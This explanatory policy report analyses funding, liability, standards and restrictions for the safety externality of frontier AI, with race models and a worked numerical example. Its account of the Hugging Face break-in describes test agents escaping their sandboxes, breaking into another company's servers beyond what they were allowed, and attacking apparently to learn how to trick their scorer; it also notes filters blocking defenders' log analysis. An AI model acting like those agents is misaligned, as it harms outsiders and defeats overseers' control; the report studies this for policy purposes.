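# Funding, regulation or restriction: choosing policy instruments for the safety externality of frontier AI

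## The safety externality and the ways governments can act on it

The safety externality of frontier AI is the part of the harm from an AI system, or of the benefit of making it safer, that falls on people other than its developer. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, weigh mostly their own gains and losses when they decide how carefully to test a model, how much to spend on safety research and how soon to release. Governments can influence these decisions by paying for safety research, charging developers for the harm or risk they cause, prescribing how they build and test models, or limiting what they may develop. Economists have studied the choice among such instruments for about a century, with pollution as the standard example.

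An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on someone else and that no price reflects. For example, a household that heats with a wood stove in a narrow street could buy a filter for 300 euros a year. Each year, the filter would spare the household 100 euros' worth of soot and coughing, and the neighbours 500 euros' worth. The household doesn't buy it because it would pay more than it gains, and the street as a whole is 300 euros a year worse off than it would be with the filter.

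The same reasoning applies to any degree of care. Let x be what a developer spends on care, L(x) the expected harm that remains, and a the share of that harm the developer bears. The developer minimises x + aL(x), so it stops spending when one more dollar of care prevents 1/a dollars of harm. For society as a whole, spending should continue until one more dollar prevents only one dollar of harm. If the developer bears a quarter of the harm, it stops when another dollar would still prevent four dollars of harm.

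Benefits can spill over too. Suppose one neighbour spends a winter finding out which firewood burns cleanest. Once word gets round, the whole street can burn it. The finding is then a public good, meaning that one person's use leaves as much for everyone else and nobody can easily keep others from using it. People tend to pay for too little of such a good because each does better by waiting for somebody else to pay. Knowledge is never used up, but its holder can keep others from using it by keeping it secret. If a developer does this with a safety technique, its rivals must repeat the work or go without.

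### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 a failed safety precaution at OpenAI harmed another company, Hugging Face, which runs a platform where companies and researchers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could break into software, and had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. The models worked as agents, so they could issue commands and act on the results over many steps. They ran in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments with no direct route to the internet.

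OpenAI described what happened in its technical report on the incident. Starting on 8 July, agents reached the internet by exploiting a flaw in Artifactory, the in-house service that supplied them with software packages. There they found exposed login credentials of Hugging Face users. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets on Hugging Face's production system, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a single worker to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours.

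No human directed the attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' messages and transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated over an improvised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received impossible tasks. The agents seemed to attack mainly to find out how the test's automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it.

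Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before the company knew whose agents had broken in, shows the burden on an outsider. Its staff worked round the clock, closed the flaws, rebuilt machines, replaced credentials and brought in forensic specialists. The company also advised users to replace their access tokens, which slightly inconvenienced a great many people. Safety measures can burden outsiders too. In this case, filters on commercial AI models blocked analysis of the attack logs because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, so Hugging Face used an openly downloadable model on its own machines.

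The incident also affected other companies. JFrog, which makes Artifactory, had to reproduce and patch the flaws. OpenAI (2026) said in its running updates on the incident that its agents had entered four accounts on four other services.

OpenAI bore some of the cost of the incident. Forlini (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, reported that the company had used 3 million hours of computing time on specialised chips to investigate, worth $4 million to $15 million according to infrastructure experts. Some or all of that may have come out of the existing research budget. OpenAI also rebuilt a compromised cluster, shut down the research model that had driven the attack and, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), delayed training runs of its most advanced models. Its customer data and products were unaffected.

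OpenAI's share of the total losses is hard to estimate because Hugging Face's disclosure did not put a figure on its own. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for the full record of what the agents had done and for $100 million worth of computing power, which the Hugging Face community would use to build cyber defences. Because the $100 million was meant for defences, it is a poor measure of the damage. By late July OpenAI had committed to neither request.

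The theory depends on what a developer weighs before an accident. OpenAI had warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity in the research network, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July responders found that someone or something had gained administrator control of Artifactory. They took it offline and applied fixes, and tests of this kind resumed on 7 July. A longer stop would have delayed OpenAI's research, while part of the benefit would have gone to people outside the company, so an externality would explain why the stop was short. Ignorance would explain it equally well, as OpenAI reported that the leaders in charge of the response had not understood what the message board meant.

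### Four failures under one name

In policy debate, the term "safety externality" tends to cover four problems, including companies ignoring other people's losses and companies misjudging the danger. These two problems need different remedies.

Harm to outsiders distorts both how many dangerous tests a company runs and how much care it takks with them, including how tightly it isolates a test, how closely it watches it and when it stops it. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a public-interest law group, objected to this failure when it sued OpenAI over the break-in. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) quotes its complaint about OpenAI's "insistence on externalizing the harms of its unsafe decision-making". Pennsylvania's attorney general also warned that the consequences of weak safeguards "can extend far beyond the companies developing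 them" (Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

Safety knowledge that rivals can use for free distorts a different choice, which is how much safety research a company does and how much of it the company publishes. (Safety research makes models of a given power less likely to cause harm, while capability research makes them more powerful.) After the break-in, OpenAI's competitor Anthropic searched its own records and, as Forlini reported, found three unrelated cases of its models doing the same thing. A rival's costly accident prompted the search, and Anthropic paid nothing for the lesson. But publishing also helps a company's competitors. The Next Web pointed out that a full record of the agents' actions would show them in detail how OpenAI's systems behave without their safeguards. Secrecy protects the incentive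 to do the research but keeps others from using the results.

The contest effect is the extra incentive to hurry that comes from wanting to beat a rival. It distorts decisions about when to start a training run, whether to interrupt one, and when to release a model. OpenAI acknowledged that its new controls came "at the cost of research velocity". A month's delay costs a company without competitors roughly a month's income, but a company in a close contest may also lose its lead. Race models are attempts to estimate how much safety a company gives up to avoid that.

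It is disputed whether this kind of haste led to the July incident. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November and blamed a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. If OpenAI is right, its own culture explains less of the problem, and the pressure that all the laboratories share may explain more. No court had ruled on the allegations when the suit was filed.

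The last of the four is hidden information, and disagreement about risk goes with it. A developer knows more about its models than its customers, insurers and regulators do. They buy, insure or permit those models on poor evidence, and the developer has less reason to look for bad news or to report it. Even the METR investigation depended on OpenAI's consent. OpenAI chose which dates the investigation covered and could redact non-public information, although Wijk and colleagues stated that, except where they noted otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions. In his complaint, as quoted in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta blames a lack of transparency for the true extent of the risk being unknown. According to the complaint, as summarised in International Business Times UK's *California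 Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

Even after full disclosure, two engineers with the same files may estimate very different odds of a catastrophe. A developer that intended to pay for every harm would still take too little care if it underestimated those odds.

These failures are distinct, so fixing some would leave others in place. If all frontier developers merged into one company, the contest effect would disappear, and the benefits of safety research would go to the company that paid for it. Outsiders would still bear harm and know less than the developer. If the developers instead stayed separate but paid in full for every harm, they would take more care, but they would still do too little of the research that rivals can copy, and each would still have some reason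 to hurry.

### How a monthly risk adds up

The break-in was a limited accident, and the companies involved could repair most of it. Much of the argument about frontier AI concerns catastrophes that would happen at most once, and for these the useful measure is the hazard rate: the chance per month that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Add up the hazard rates over a period and call the sum H. The chance of getting through the whole period unharmed is exp(−H), because each month's hazard applies only to the chance that is left after the months before it. The probability of a catastrophe within the period is therefore

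P = 1 − exp(−H).

A hazard of 1 percent a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard H of 0.12 and a probability of catastrophe P of about 11 percent. P is slightly below 12 percent because a first catastrophe can happen only once, so one in March rules out one in April. The 1 percent figure is only an illustration.

A policy can lower H by making each month less dangerous or by reducing the number of dangerous months. Halving either lowers the 11 percent to about 6. Slower development may give safety research time to catch up, but it may also add dangerous months by prolonging a period in which hazardous models are already running.

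### The instruments and the dispute over them

Governments have four broad kinds of instrument. In the table, "compute" means the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run models.

| Instrument | What the government does | Choice it acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Public support | Pays for safety research or supplies compute for it | How much safety research people do and share |
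| Taxes and liability | Charges for risk in advance, or makes developers pay for harm afterwards | How much care developers take and how much risky activity they undertake |
| Standards | Requires certain tests, protections or reports | How developers build, test and protect models |
| Restrictions | Caps compute, pauses development or bans a release | How fast and how far developers advance |

The reactions to the Hugging Face break-in covered most of this range. Delangue's request for compute was a call for support, though he addressed it to a company rather than a government. California is using liability: it wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and pay $2,500 for each proven violation. The state and the law group also want a judge to order changes in OpenAI's practices, which could have the same effect as a standard. OpenAI said it would help advance safety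 standards for the whole industry. Lotz reported that, in a separate case, Florida's attorney general asked a court to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing its technology further.

The main dispute is between people who would fund safety research without restricting development and those who would slow development down. Supporters of funding argue that safety research is what the market undersupplies. They add that a slowdown would postpone the benefits that more capable models bring to users and to science, and that a country that restrains its own developers may only let others take the lead. Those who favour slowing down reply that a grant does not remove developers' reason to hurry or oblige them to use what the researchers find, and that some safety problems may take years to solve however much money is available.

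Supporters of funding can appeal to the targeting principle in economics, which holds that the best remedy acts directly on the distorted choice. Opponents can accept the principle but argue that the distorted choice is the speed of development. The answer depends largely on two quantities that nobody has measured well: how much the hazard rate would fall with more safety research, and how much it depends on the pace of development.

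## When the direct remedy is the best one

In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), Arthur Pigou described what economists now call an externality as a gap between an investment's private net product, which goes to the investor, and its social net product, which also counts the effects on everyone else. Where the two differ, a government may be able to improve matters with a tax or a subsidy.

A Pigouvian tax is a charge equal to the harm that an action imposes on others. The household with the wood stove would owe 500 euros a year for the soot that a filter would keep from its neighbours, so it would buy the filter for 300. According to Conversable Economist's *Pigouvian Taxes and Bounties* (2017), Pigou's chapter also gives some support to the fear that governments will struggle to apply such taxes.

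What a government taxes matters as much as the rate. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) compares two taxes on data centres. A tax on the electricity they use encourages them to use less, while a tax on the capacity they reserve encourages them to keep their demand steady. A government that wants AI developers to be careful therefore has to decide which of their choices it wants to change.

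### Matching instruments to targets

The Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen (1959) treated economic policy as a system of equations in which the aims are given and the means are the unknowns. His best-known result is that a government can generally reach fixed targets only if it has as many independent instruments as independent targets. For example, a central bank with a single interest rate cannot usually fix both inflation and the exchange rate.

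At least four separate failures affect frontier AI, so under Tinbergen's rule a government should expect to need several instruments. The rule does not determine which instrument to use on which problem.

Econlib's *Jagdish Bhagwati* traces the targeting principle to a 1963 article by Jagdish Bhagwati and V. K. Ramaswami on how a country should respond to a distortion in its own economy. According to Panagariya's *Bhagwati and Ramaswami* (2006), the article showed that a small trading country should deal with such a distortion at its source, and that free trade could remain the right policy.

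Suppose steelmakers train workers who later take their skills to other industries. The steelmakers ignore this benefit and produce too little steel. A tariff on foreign steel would raise the domestic price and therefore domestic output, but some buyers would go without steel that was worth more to them than it cost to import. A subsidy for steel production would raise output without that loss.

Costinot and Werning (2026), in *Should We Tax Trade?*, call the tariff "acupuncture with a fork". They give a formula for when the fork is still useful. Let H be the harm that one more unit of an externality does to others, tₑ the charge that the government already places on the externality itself, and Δe/Δm the change in the externality when imports rise by one unit. If correcting the externality is the only aim, the best tariff is

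t = (H − tₑ) × Δe/Δm.

If the direct charge equals the harm, the bracket is zero and so is the tariff. If the charge covers only 60 percent of the harm, the tariff should cover the other 40 percent, scaled by how strongly imports affect the externality. Costinot and Werning treat trade as one technology among many, so the same reasoning applies if m stands for AI capability instead of imports. They mention AI as a technology whose progress a government might sometimes have reason to limit.

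Bhagwati (1969), in *The Generalized Theory of Distortions and Welfare*, used the principle to rank policies. For an externality in production, a tax or subsidy on production comes first. A tariff and a tax or subsidy on inputs come next, in no fixed order, and a tax on consumption does not help. If the country is instead large enough to move world prices, the distortion is in trade itself, and a tariff comes first. Bhagwati (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Commercial Policy*, had already sorted the arguments for intervention by the policy each supports as the best remedy. Avinash Dixit's 1985 chapter on tax policy in open economies is a modern treatment of these ideas.

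Whether an instrument is direct depends on the problem it is meant to solve. A limit on AI development is an indirect remedy for too little safety research but a direct remedy for too much haste. Bhagwati added that when a government has already decided, for non-economic reasons, to hold something at a given level, the most efficient way to do so is to act on that thing directly. For example, a government that had decided for reasons of national security that no company may train models beyond a certain capability would do best to limit capability.

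### When one distortion has to stay

Under the targeting principle, a government should correct each distortion at its source. In 1956, Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster considered the case where it cannot correct one of them. Their general theorem of the second best is that if an economy cannot meet one of the conditions for an optimum, meeting the others is in general no longer desirable.

A monopolist that pollutes a town, for example, keeps its output low to keep its price high, and so it also pollutes less than competing firms would. If the government breaks up the monopoly without limiting the pollution, output and pollution both rise, and the town may end up worse off.

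Bhagwati found the same pattern in trade. Shrinking the only distortion in an economy raises welfare, apart from some technical exceptions, but shrinking one of several may lower it. He also showed that economic growth can make a country poorer ("immiserising growth") if it enlarges the loss from an uncorrected distortion. For the same reason, more capable AI is not necessarily a gain, even though people can always decline to use it. More options help only if people choose well among them, and a developer that ignores three quarters of the harm does not choose well for society.

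Economists disagree about how much the theorem of the second best limits practical policy advice. Ng argued that, under quite general conditions, a government that cannot reach even a second-best optimum should still meet the first-best conditions wherever it can. Lipsey (2012), in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, rejected this, arguing that the effect of any policy change depends on its context. If Lipsey is right, there is no general presumption in favour of either side in the AI dispute. Funding safety research and leaving development alone could make things better or worse, and so could limiting development without fixing the shortage of safety research.

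An imperfect direct remedy can justify adding an indirect one, but the indirect one may be worth using only very slightly. Costinot and Werning considered a tariff on Chinese goods as a supplement to the American income tax, which redistributes income only crudely. They calculated that the best tariff was 0.07 percent, using income tax rates and estimates of how Chinese competition had changed American wages and how people's work responds to pay. Anyone who defends limits on AI because subsidies are imperfect must therefore also show that capability has a large effect on harm.

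### The argument for paying and not slowing

Developers do too little for safety, so by the targeting principle a government should pay for safety and not slow AI down. This argument needs four further premises:

- The safety externality distorts only the choice of safety effort.
- The government can recognise safety effort when it pays for it.
- No other distortion pushes capability away from its best level.
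- Raising the public money costs society little more than the sum raised.

Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, takes a position close to this one. He proposes tax credits and other rewards for safety, and argues that credits and procurement incentives "neither impose compliance costs nor slow development". His case is partly political, since he sees little support in Washington for mandates and prohibitions and expects rewards to meet less resistance. He thinks rewards would produce the safety knowledge that later mandates need, and doesn't claim that they make other regulation unnecessary.

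### An example with two choices

The following example, whose model and numbers are invented for this report, tests the first premise. A developer chooses a capability level c and a safety effort s. Capability brings a benefit of 10c − c²/2, and safety costs s. Expected harm is kc²/s, where k measures how dangerous the technology is. The developer bears a quarter of the harm, and outsiders bear the rest. Net social value is the benefit minus the cost of safety and all of the harm.

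The ratio r = s/c is safety effort per unit of capability. Each unit of capability costs the developer r in safety and k/(4r) in harm. The sum is smallest at r = √k/2, where it equals √k. The developer adds capability until the benefit of one more unit, 10 − c, falls to √k. With k = 4, it chooses r = 1, c = 8 and s = 8.

Society bears all of the harm, so a unit of capability costs it r + k/r. This cost is lowest at r = √k, where it equals 2√k. With k = 4, the best choices are r = 2, c = 6 and s = 12. The developer therefore spends half as much on safety per unit of capability as it should, and it builds too much capability. Both errors arise because the developer does not bear all of the harm. The premise that only safety effort is distorted is therefore false here, even though the example contains no other market failure. The premise would hold if harm depended on safety effort alone, say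 as k/s. The developer would then choose the right capability without intervention, and a safety subsidy could fully correct the distortion.

| Policy | c, s at k = 4 | Net value at k = 4 | c, s at k = 9 | Net value at k = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 8, 8 | 8 | 7, 10.5 | −7 |
| 75 percent safety subsidy | 9, 18 | 13.5 | 8.5, 25.5 | −2.1 |
| Best cap on capability alone | 5, 5 | 12.5 | 2.5, 3.75 | 3.1 |
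| Safety mandate paid by the developer (s = 2c or 3c) | 7.5, 15 | 16.9 | 6.25, 18.75 | 5.5 |
| Both choices corrected | 6, 12 | 18 | 4, 12 | 8 |

With the subsidy, the developer pays a quarter of the cost of safety and a quarter of the harm. Because the two shares are equal, it weighs safety against harm as society would and chooses the right ratio, r = 2 at k = 4. But a unit of capability now costs the developer 1, compared with 2 before the subsidy and a true cost of 4, so the developer raises capability from 8 to 9. Expected harm still falls from 32 to 18 because each unit is much safer. Similarly, a grant for stove filters would make each stove burn cleaner but lead a few more households to heat with wood.

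The cap reduces capability but leaves the developer's ratio at r = 1. Each unit of capability then costs society 5 (1 in safety and 4 in harm), so the best cap is the level at which the benefit of one more unit equals 5.

The subsidy does better than the cap at k = 4 but worse at k = 9, and the two tie at a k of about 4.9. This is because the subsidised developer pays √k/2 for a unit of capability that costs society 2√k, and the gap widens as the technology becomes more dangerous. At k = 9 the developer pays 1.5 per unit and builds 8.5 units. Their average benefit is 5.75, less than the 6 that each costs society, so society loses overall. Under a cap, every unit is less safe than it should be, but the developer builds far fewer of them.

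A complete ban would be worth zero, which is better than either no policy or the subsidy at k = 9. Without a policy, the technology leaves society worse off than if nobody had invented it, as in Bhagwati's immiserising growth.

Lowering the subsidy rate helps a little. A rate of 75 percent would be right if capability were fixed, but the subsidy also raises capability, so the best rate is about 70 percent at k = 4 and 66 percent at k = 9. At these rates, the net values rise only to 13.6 and −1.6. The subsidy is still better than having no policy at both danger levels, and remains so until k reaches about 20. In this example, then, paying for safety is often better than doing nothing but not better than limiting capability.

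The mandate does better than both the subsidy and the cap. Like the subsidy, it acts directly on safety effort, but the developer pays for it, so capability becomes more expensive and the developer builds less of it. The targeting principle identifies which choice to correct but doesn't settle who should pay. A supporter of funding who relies on the principle therefore needs a separate reason to prefer a subsidy to a mandate.

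A tax of 75 percent of expected harm would correct both choices. The developer already bears the other quarter, so it would then bear the full expected harm and choose c = 6 and s = 12 at k = 4 without a rule for either. One instrument is enough here because the same unpaid cost caused both errors. In practice, the tax would require a credible estimate of expected harm, which is very hard to produce for rare catastrophes.

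Without a harm tax, the government could follow Tinbergen's rule and use two instruments. At k = 4, the 75 percent subsidy reaches the best outcome if the government combines it with a cap at c = 6 or a charge of 3 per unit of capability. Changing the price of safety alone cannot reach that outcome. To bring capability down to 6 this way, the government would have to tax safety until it cost the developer four times as much, and safety effort would fall to 3.

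The example has one developer, one country and one period, so it leaves out racing, copying and the chance for safety research to catch up over time. It also assumes that the developer judges the danger correctly and can pay its share of even the largest loss, and that the government knows k, sees both choices and raises money without cost. Nobody has measured anything like k for frontier AI, so the example cannot show whether the real value is above or below 4.9.

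### Whether capability responds

The subsidy is less effective than it could be because it makes capability cheaper. Arbel would probably dispute that this happens in practice, since he holds that developers' incentives to invest in capabilities are "already saturated". This may mean that developers already build as fast as chips, data centres and staff allow, and that cheaper safety would not speed them up.

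If so, the subsidy looks considerably better. If capability stays at 8 when the subsidy is introduced, the net value at k = 4 is 16 instead of 13.5. At k = 9, with capability fixed at 7, the net value is 3.5, slightly above the cap's 3.1. The choice between funding and restriction in this example therefore depends largely on how strongly capability responds to the cost of safety. Even with complete saturation, though, capability would remain above its best level, so adding a cap to the subsidy would still help.

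OpenAI's research slowed after the Hugging Face break-in, which suggests that the pace does respond. But controls can slow research by taking up engineers' time and restricting what they may do, and a subsidy wouldn't necessarily make up for the lost time.

### Other distortions

The premise that nothing else distorts capability can be wrong, because other distortions can push capability too high or too low. Suppose that being ahead of a rival is worth an extra 2 per unit of capability to the developer but nothing to society, because the rival loses whatever lead the developer gains. At k = 4, net social value without any policy falls from 8 to 0. The subsidised developer now builds 11 units, and the subsidy yields only 5.5, while the cap still yields 12.5. The tax on expected harm yields 16, down from 18, because it doesn't correct the incentive to race.

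Suppose instead that there is no race, and that users and scientists gain 2 per unit of capability for which the developer cannot charge. The best capability level rises from 6 to 8, and the highest possible net value is 32. Net value is 24 without any policy and 24.5 with the best cap alone, which is now 7. The subsidy yields 31.5, more than the 30 from the tax on expected harm. The harm tax would be perfect if harm were the only problem, but here it discourages capability that society wants, while the subsidy's side effect happens to move capability in a useful direction. This is an example of the theory of the second best, and it gives supporters of funding their strongest reason to leave development alone.

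The race and the benefits that developers don't charge for probably both exist. Justifying the subsidy on these grounds requires evidence that the benefits outsiders receive from faster progress outweigh the waste from racing, and the targeting principle cannot provide it.

### Recognising safety and paying for it

A subsidy also depends on the government's ability to recognise safety work. Arbel says the most serious objection to research subsidies is that safety investment is hard to tell from general capability work, and he notes that many safety benchmarks appear to track general capability. He and his co-author Mirit Eyal propose attestation and audits. He adds that companies would be irrational to use elaborate schemes to divert modest safety subsidies into capability research, since they already have ample reason to fund that research and diverting the money would risk their reputations.

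This reply works better against diversion than against relabelling. A company that describes existing capability work as safety work collects the credit without moving any money or people, so the public pays for little or no additional safety. Where the work serves both purposes, the subsidy also lowers the cost of capability work, the side effect that already counts against the subsidy in the example.

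The remaining premise concerns the cost of public money. A government could raise money at no extra cost if it could use lump-sum taxes, which people cannot avoid by changing their behaviour. Costinot and Werning note that unrestricted lump-sum transfers do not exist in practice and find it hard to imagine that they ever will. Real taxes discourage some work, saving or trade, so raising a dollar usually costs the economy more than a dollar.

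In the example with k = 4, the subsidy beats the cap by only 1, but the government has to pay 75 percent of a safety bill of 18, or 13.5. The cap therefore comes out ahead if raising each dollar of revenue costs the economy more than about 7 cents beyond the dollar itself. The mandate requires no subsidy, and the tax on expected harm would bring in 9. Arbel describes his measures as low-cost. A credit for a narrow category of research could indeed be cheap, but it would close less of the gap in safety effort.

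## Why competing developers spend too little on safety

The earlier example assumed a value for the incentive to race. Researchers who model AI races try to derive it from what a developer can win, what its rivals do and how much of the danger it bears. Their results matter for the choice of instrument because a developer that cuts safety to win may respond poorly to policies that only make safety cheaper.

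### Cutting safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the first formal model of an AI race. In it, n teams compete to build the first true AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so a team can improve its chances by lowering s. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each other team, while a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. The parameter e ("enmity") measures how much a team minds losing.

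Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth se more to it than losing. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. In equilibrium, where no team gains by changing its own choice alone, the two effects balance at

s = µ/(en),

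or at full safety if µ is at least en. With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses s = 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams it is 80 percent.

If e were 0, every team would choose full safety, so the contest effect causes all of the lost safety in this model. A grant to cover the cost of safety work wouldn't help, because the only disadvantage of safety here is a lower chance of winning.

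Armstrong and colleagues also found that the race is more dangerous when teams have more information. With two teams, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent if each team learns its own capability, because a team that knows it is weak gives up more safety. Adding teams usually increases the danger too, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, a larger field makes it less likely that a weak, reckless team wins.

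### More firms and richer firms

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of being first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Safety makes a catastrophe less likely but delays arrival. In the model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to cause a catastrophe when it arrives.

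In the model, firms also race when their number exceeds a critical level, even though they expect to lose from achieving AGI. For example, suppose that AGI is worth 50 to the firm that builds it, that a catastrophe costs every firm 100, and that the chance of catastrophe is 40 percent whoever wins. Building AGI is then worth 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 100 = −10, and every firm would be better off if nobody built it. But a firm that stays out while a rival builds it can expect −40, so it prefers to race. In an account of the paper published by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works, Dziuda explains that firms that would suffer the catastrophe anyway "may as well participate".

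Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. Below the critical number of firms, it also makes a catastrophe less likely, because firms can invest in safety as well as speed, but above that number it makes a catastrophe more likely. Limiting compute could therefore backfire in an industry with few firms, and subsidizing it could backfire in an industry with many. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain, and the paper also offers a case for a cautious public developer.

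It is unclear whether the frontier industry has more or fewer firms than the critical number. There are only a few leading developers, which might put it below. But some of their leaders warn that AI could cause a catastrophe while investing billions in building it, as they would if the industry were above the critical number. They would also do so if they thought the gains outweighed the risk.

### When rivals can hold back

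Firms in a real race can watch each other and change speed. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked when two such firms would slow down without government intervention. Each firm chooses how fast its capability grows, from 0 (a pause) to 1. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and public preparedness, rises at a fixed speed g below 1. There is no danger while both firms' capabilities stay at or below the threshold. If either goes above it, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at the lower rate β with its rival's.

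In the simplest case, the hazard rate above the threshold is a constant, λ. Two firms that start level can both keep to the threshold ("pacing") or both race. Racing makes their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), so both prefer pacing if λ is larger than that. If one firm has a small lead and its rival will race whatever happens, the leader can avoid the hazard until the rival catches up by slowing to the threshold, but it gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α. It therefore slows down only if λ is larger than that amount.

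These two cutoffs produce three outcomes:

| Hazard rate | What the firms do |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | They race, and lasting joint pacing is impossible |
| Between the cutoffs | Racing and pacing are both equilibria |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not |

In the middle range, firms can get stuck racing. In one of the paper's examples, two firms that start level would each earn about 16 percent more if both paced than if both raced, but a leader that slows down while its rival races on loses about 1.5 percent.

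The model provides a new argument for funding safety research, because pacing becomes easier to sustain if the research makes the threshold rise faster. With α = 2 and β = 1, raising g from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the cutoffs from 0.5 and 1 to 0.2 and 0.4, so firms facing a hazard of 0.9 would no longer have a racing equilibrium. But if the hazard starts at zero and grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold, a racing equilibrium can survive however close g comes to 1. Research that instead makes it less deadly to run ahead of the threshold lowers the hazard, which encourages racing. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager modelled safety subsidies directly in 2023.

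Secrecy makes pacing harder. If a firm can hide new models for a time L before deploying them, it can build a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival reacts. In the middle range, pacing survives only if L is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance to an outside evaluator. Armstrong and colleagues found information harmful, and the results differ because their teams choose only once. Those teams can use what they learn about their rivals to judge how much risk to take, but they can't respond if a rival speeds up.

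### How much of the haste comes from the contest

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimated how much faster rivals develop AI than they would under a limit that binds them all. His model covers a takeoff period, from when AI can automate machine learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three developers each devote a constant share of their compute to capability research and 5 percent to safety research, and use the rest to serve customers.

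The hazard consists of state risk, which builds up with time spent at a capability level, and step risk, which comes with each advance to a higher level. Safety knowledge accumulates over time and lowers both. A catastrophe at any developer destroys the future profits of all three. If there is no catastrophe, one developer wins a commercial prize, and the earlier a developer arrives relative to the others, the better its chance of winning.

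Gan's key quantity is the value of a month, V, which is the amount by which one more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard. Delay also costs r a month because profits come later. A common rule that served the developers' joint interest would slow them down as long as V exceeded r. But a single developer among N counts only V/N, its own part of the reduction, and it loses some of its odds of winning the prize as well as r. It accepts another month only if

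V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where π is the prize's share of the industry's total value and κ measures how much a head start improves a developer's odds.

With Gan's numbers, the right-hand side is about 8.3 percent a month, compared with 0.25 percent under the common rule. Discounting accounts for 0.25 percentage points. The hazard externality, which arises because each developer ignores the danger its speed creates for the other two, adds 0.5 points, and the contest effect adds 7.5.

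In the model, the racing developers spend half their compute on capability research and get through the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they spend 0.06 percent of their compute on this research and take 69 months, and the probability is 6 percent. The research still gets done because compute in the model doubles every six months, whatever the developers do.

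The contest effect's share of the 69-point gap depends on the order in which Gan removes the two causes. If he removes the contest effect first, the probability falls from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap. If he removes the hazard externality first, the probability falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest effect then closes 39 percent of the gap. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A developer that ignores two thirds of the hazard gives three times as much weight to every gain from speed, including the prize.

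| | 75 percent risk at full speed | 25 percent risk at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Share of gap closed by removing the contest effect before the hazard externality | 91% | 69% |
| Share closed by removing it after the hazard externality | 39% | 20% |
| Average of both orders | 65% | 44% |

### What Gan's numbers rest on

Gan's calibration is illustrative and the work of a single author. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are judgements rather than measurements. Gan chose κ so that racing developers would spend half their compute on capability research. The contest effect is therefore whatever discounting and the hazard externality do not explain. If developers hurry because they want revenue sooner or because they underestimate the danger, the estimated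 contest effect wrongly includes that haste.

The results are sensitive to several inputs:

- **The danger at full speed.** If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 percent, discounting and the hazard externality alone push developers past the 50 percent research share, without any contest.
- **The length of the takeoff.** If it is shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ makes a 50 percent share an equilibrium. If Gan keeps κ at its original value instead, developers race even harder.
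- **The contest and the prize.** Halving κ lowers the probability of catastrophe in the race to 49 percent, and doubling it raises the probability to 81 percent. Halving the prize's share of industry value also lowers it to 49 percent.
- **The number of developers.** The probability is 53 percent with two developers and 81 percent with four.
- **What safety research achieves.** If safety knowledge didn't accumulate, delay would only add danger, and even the common rule would not slow development.

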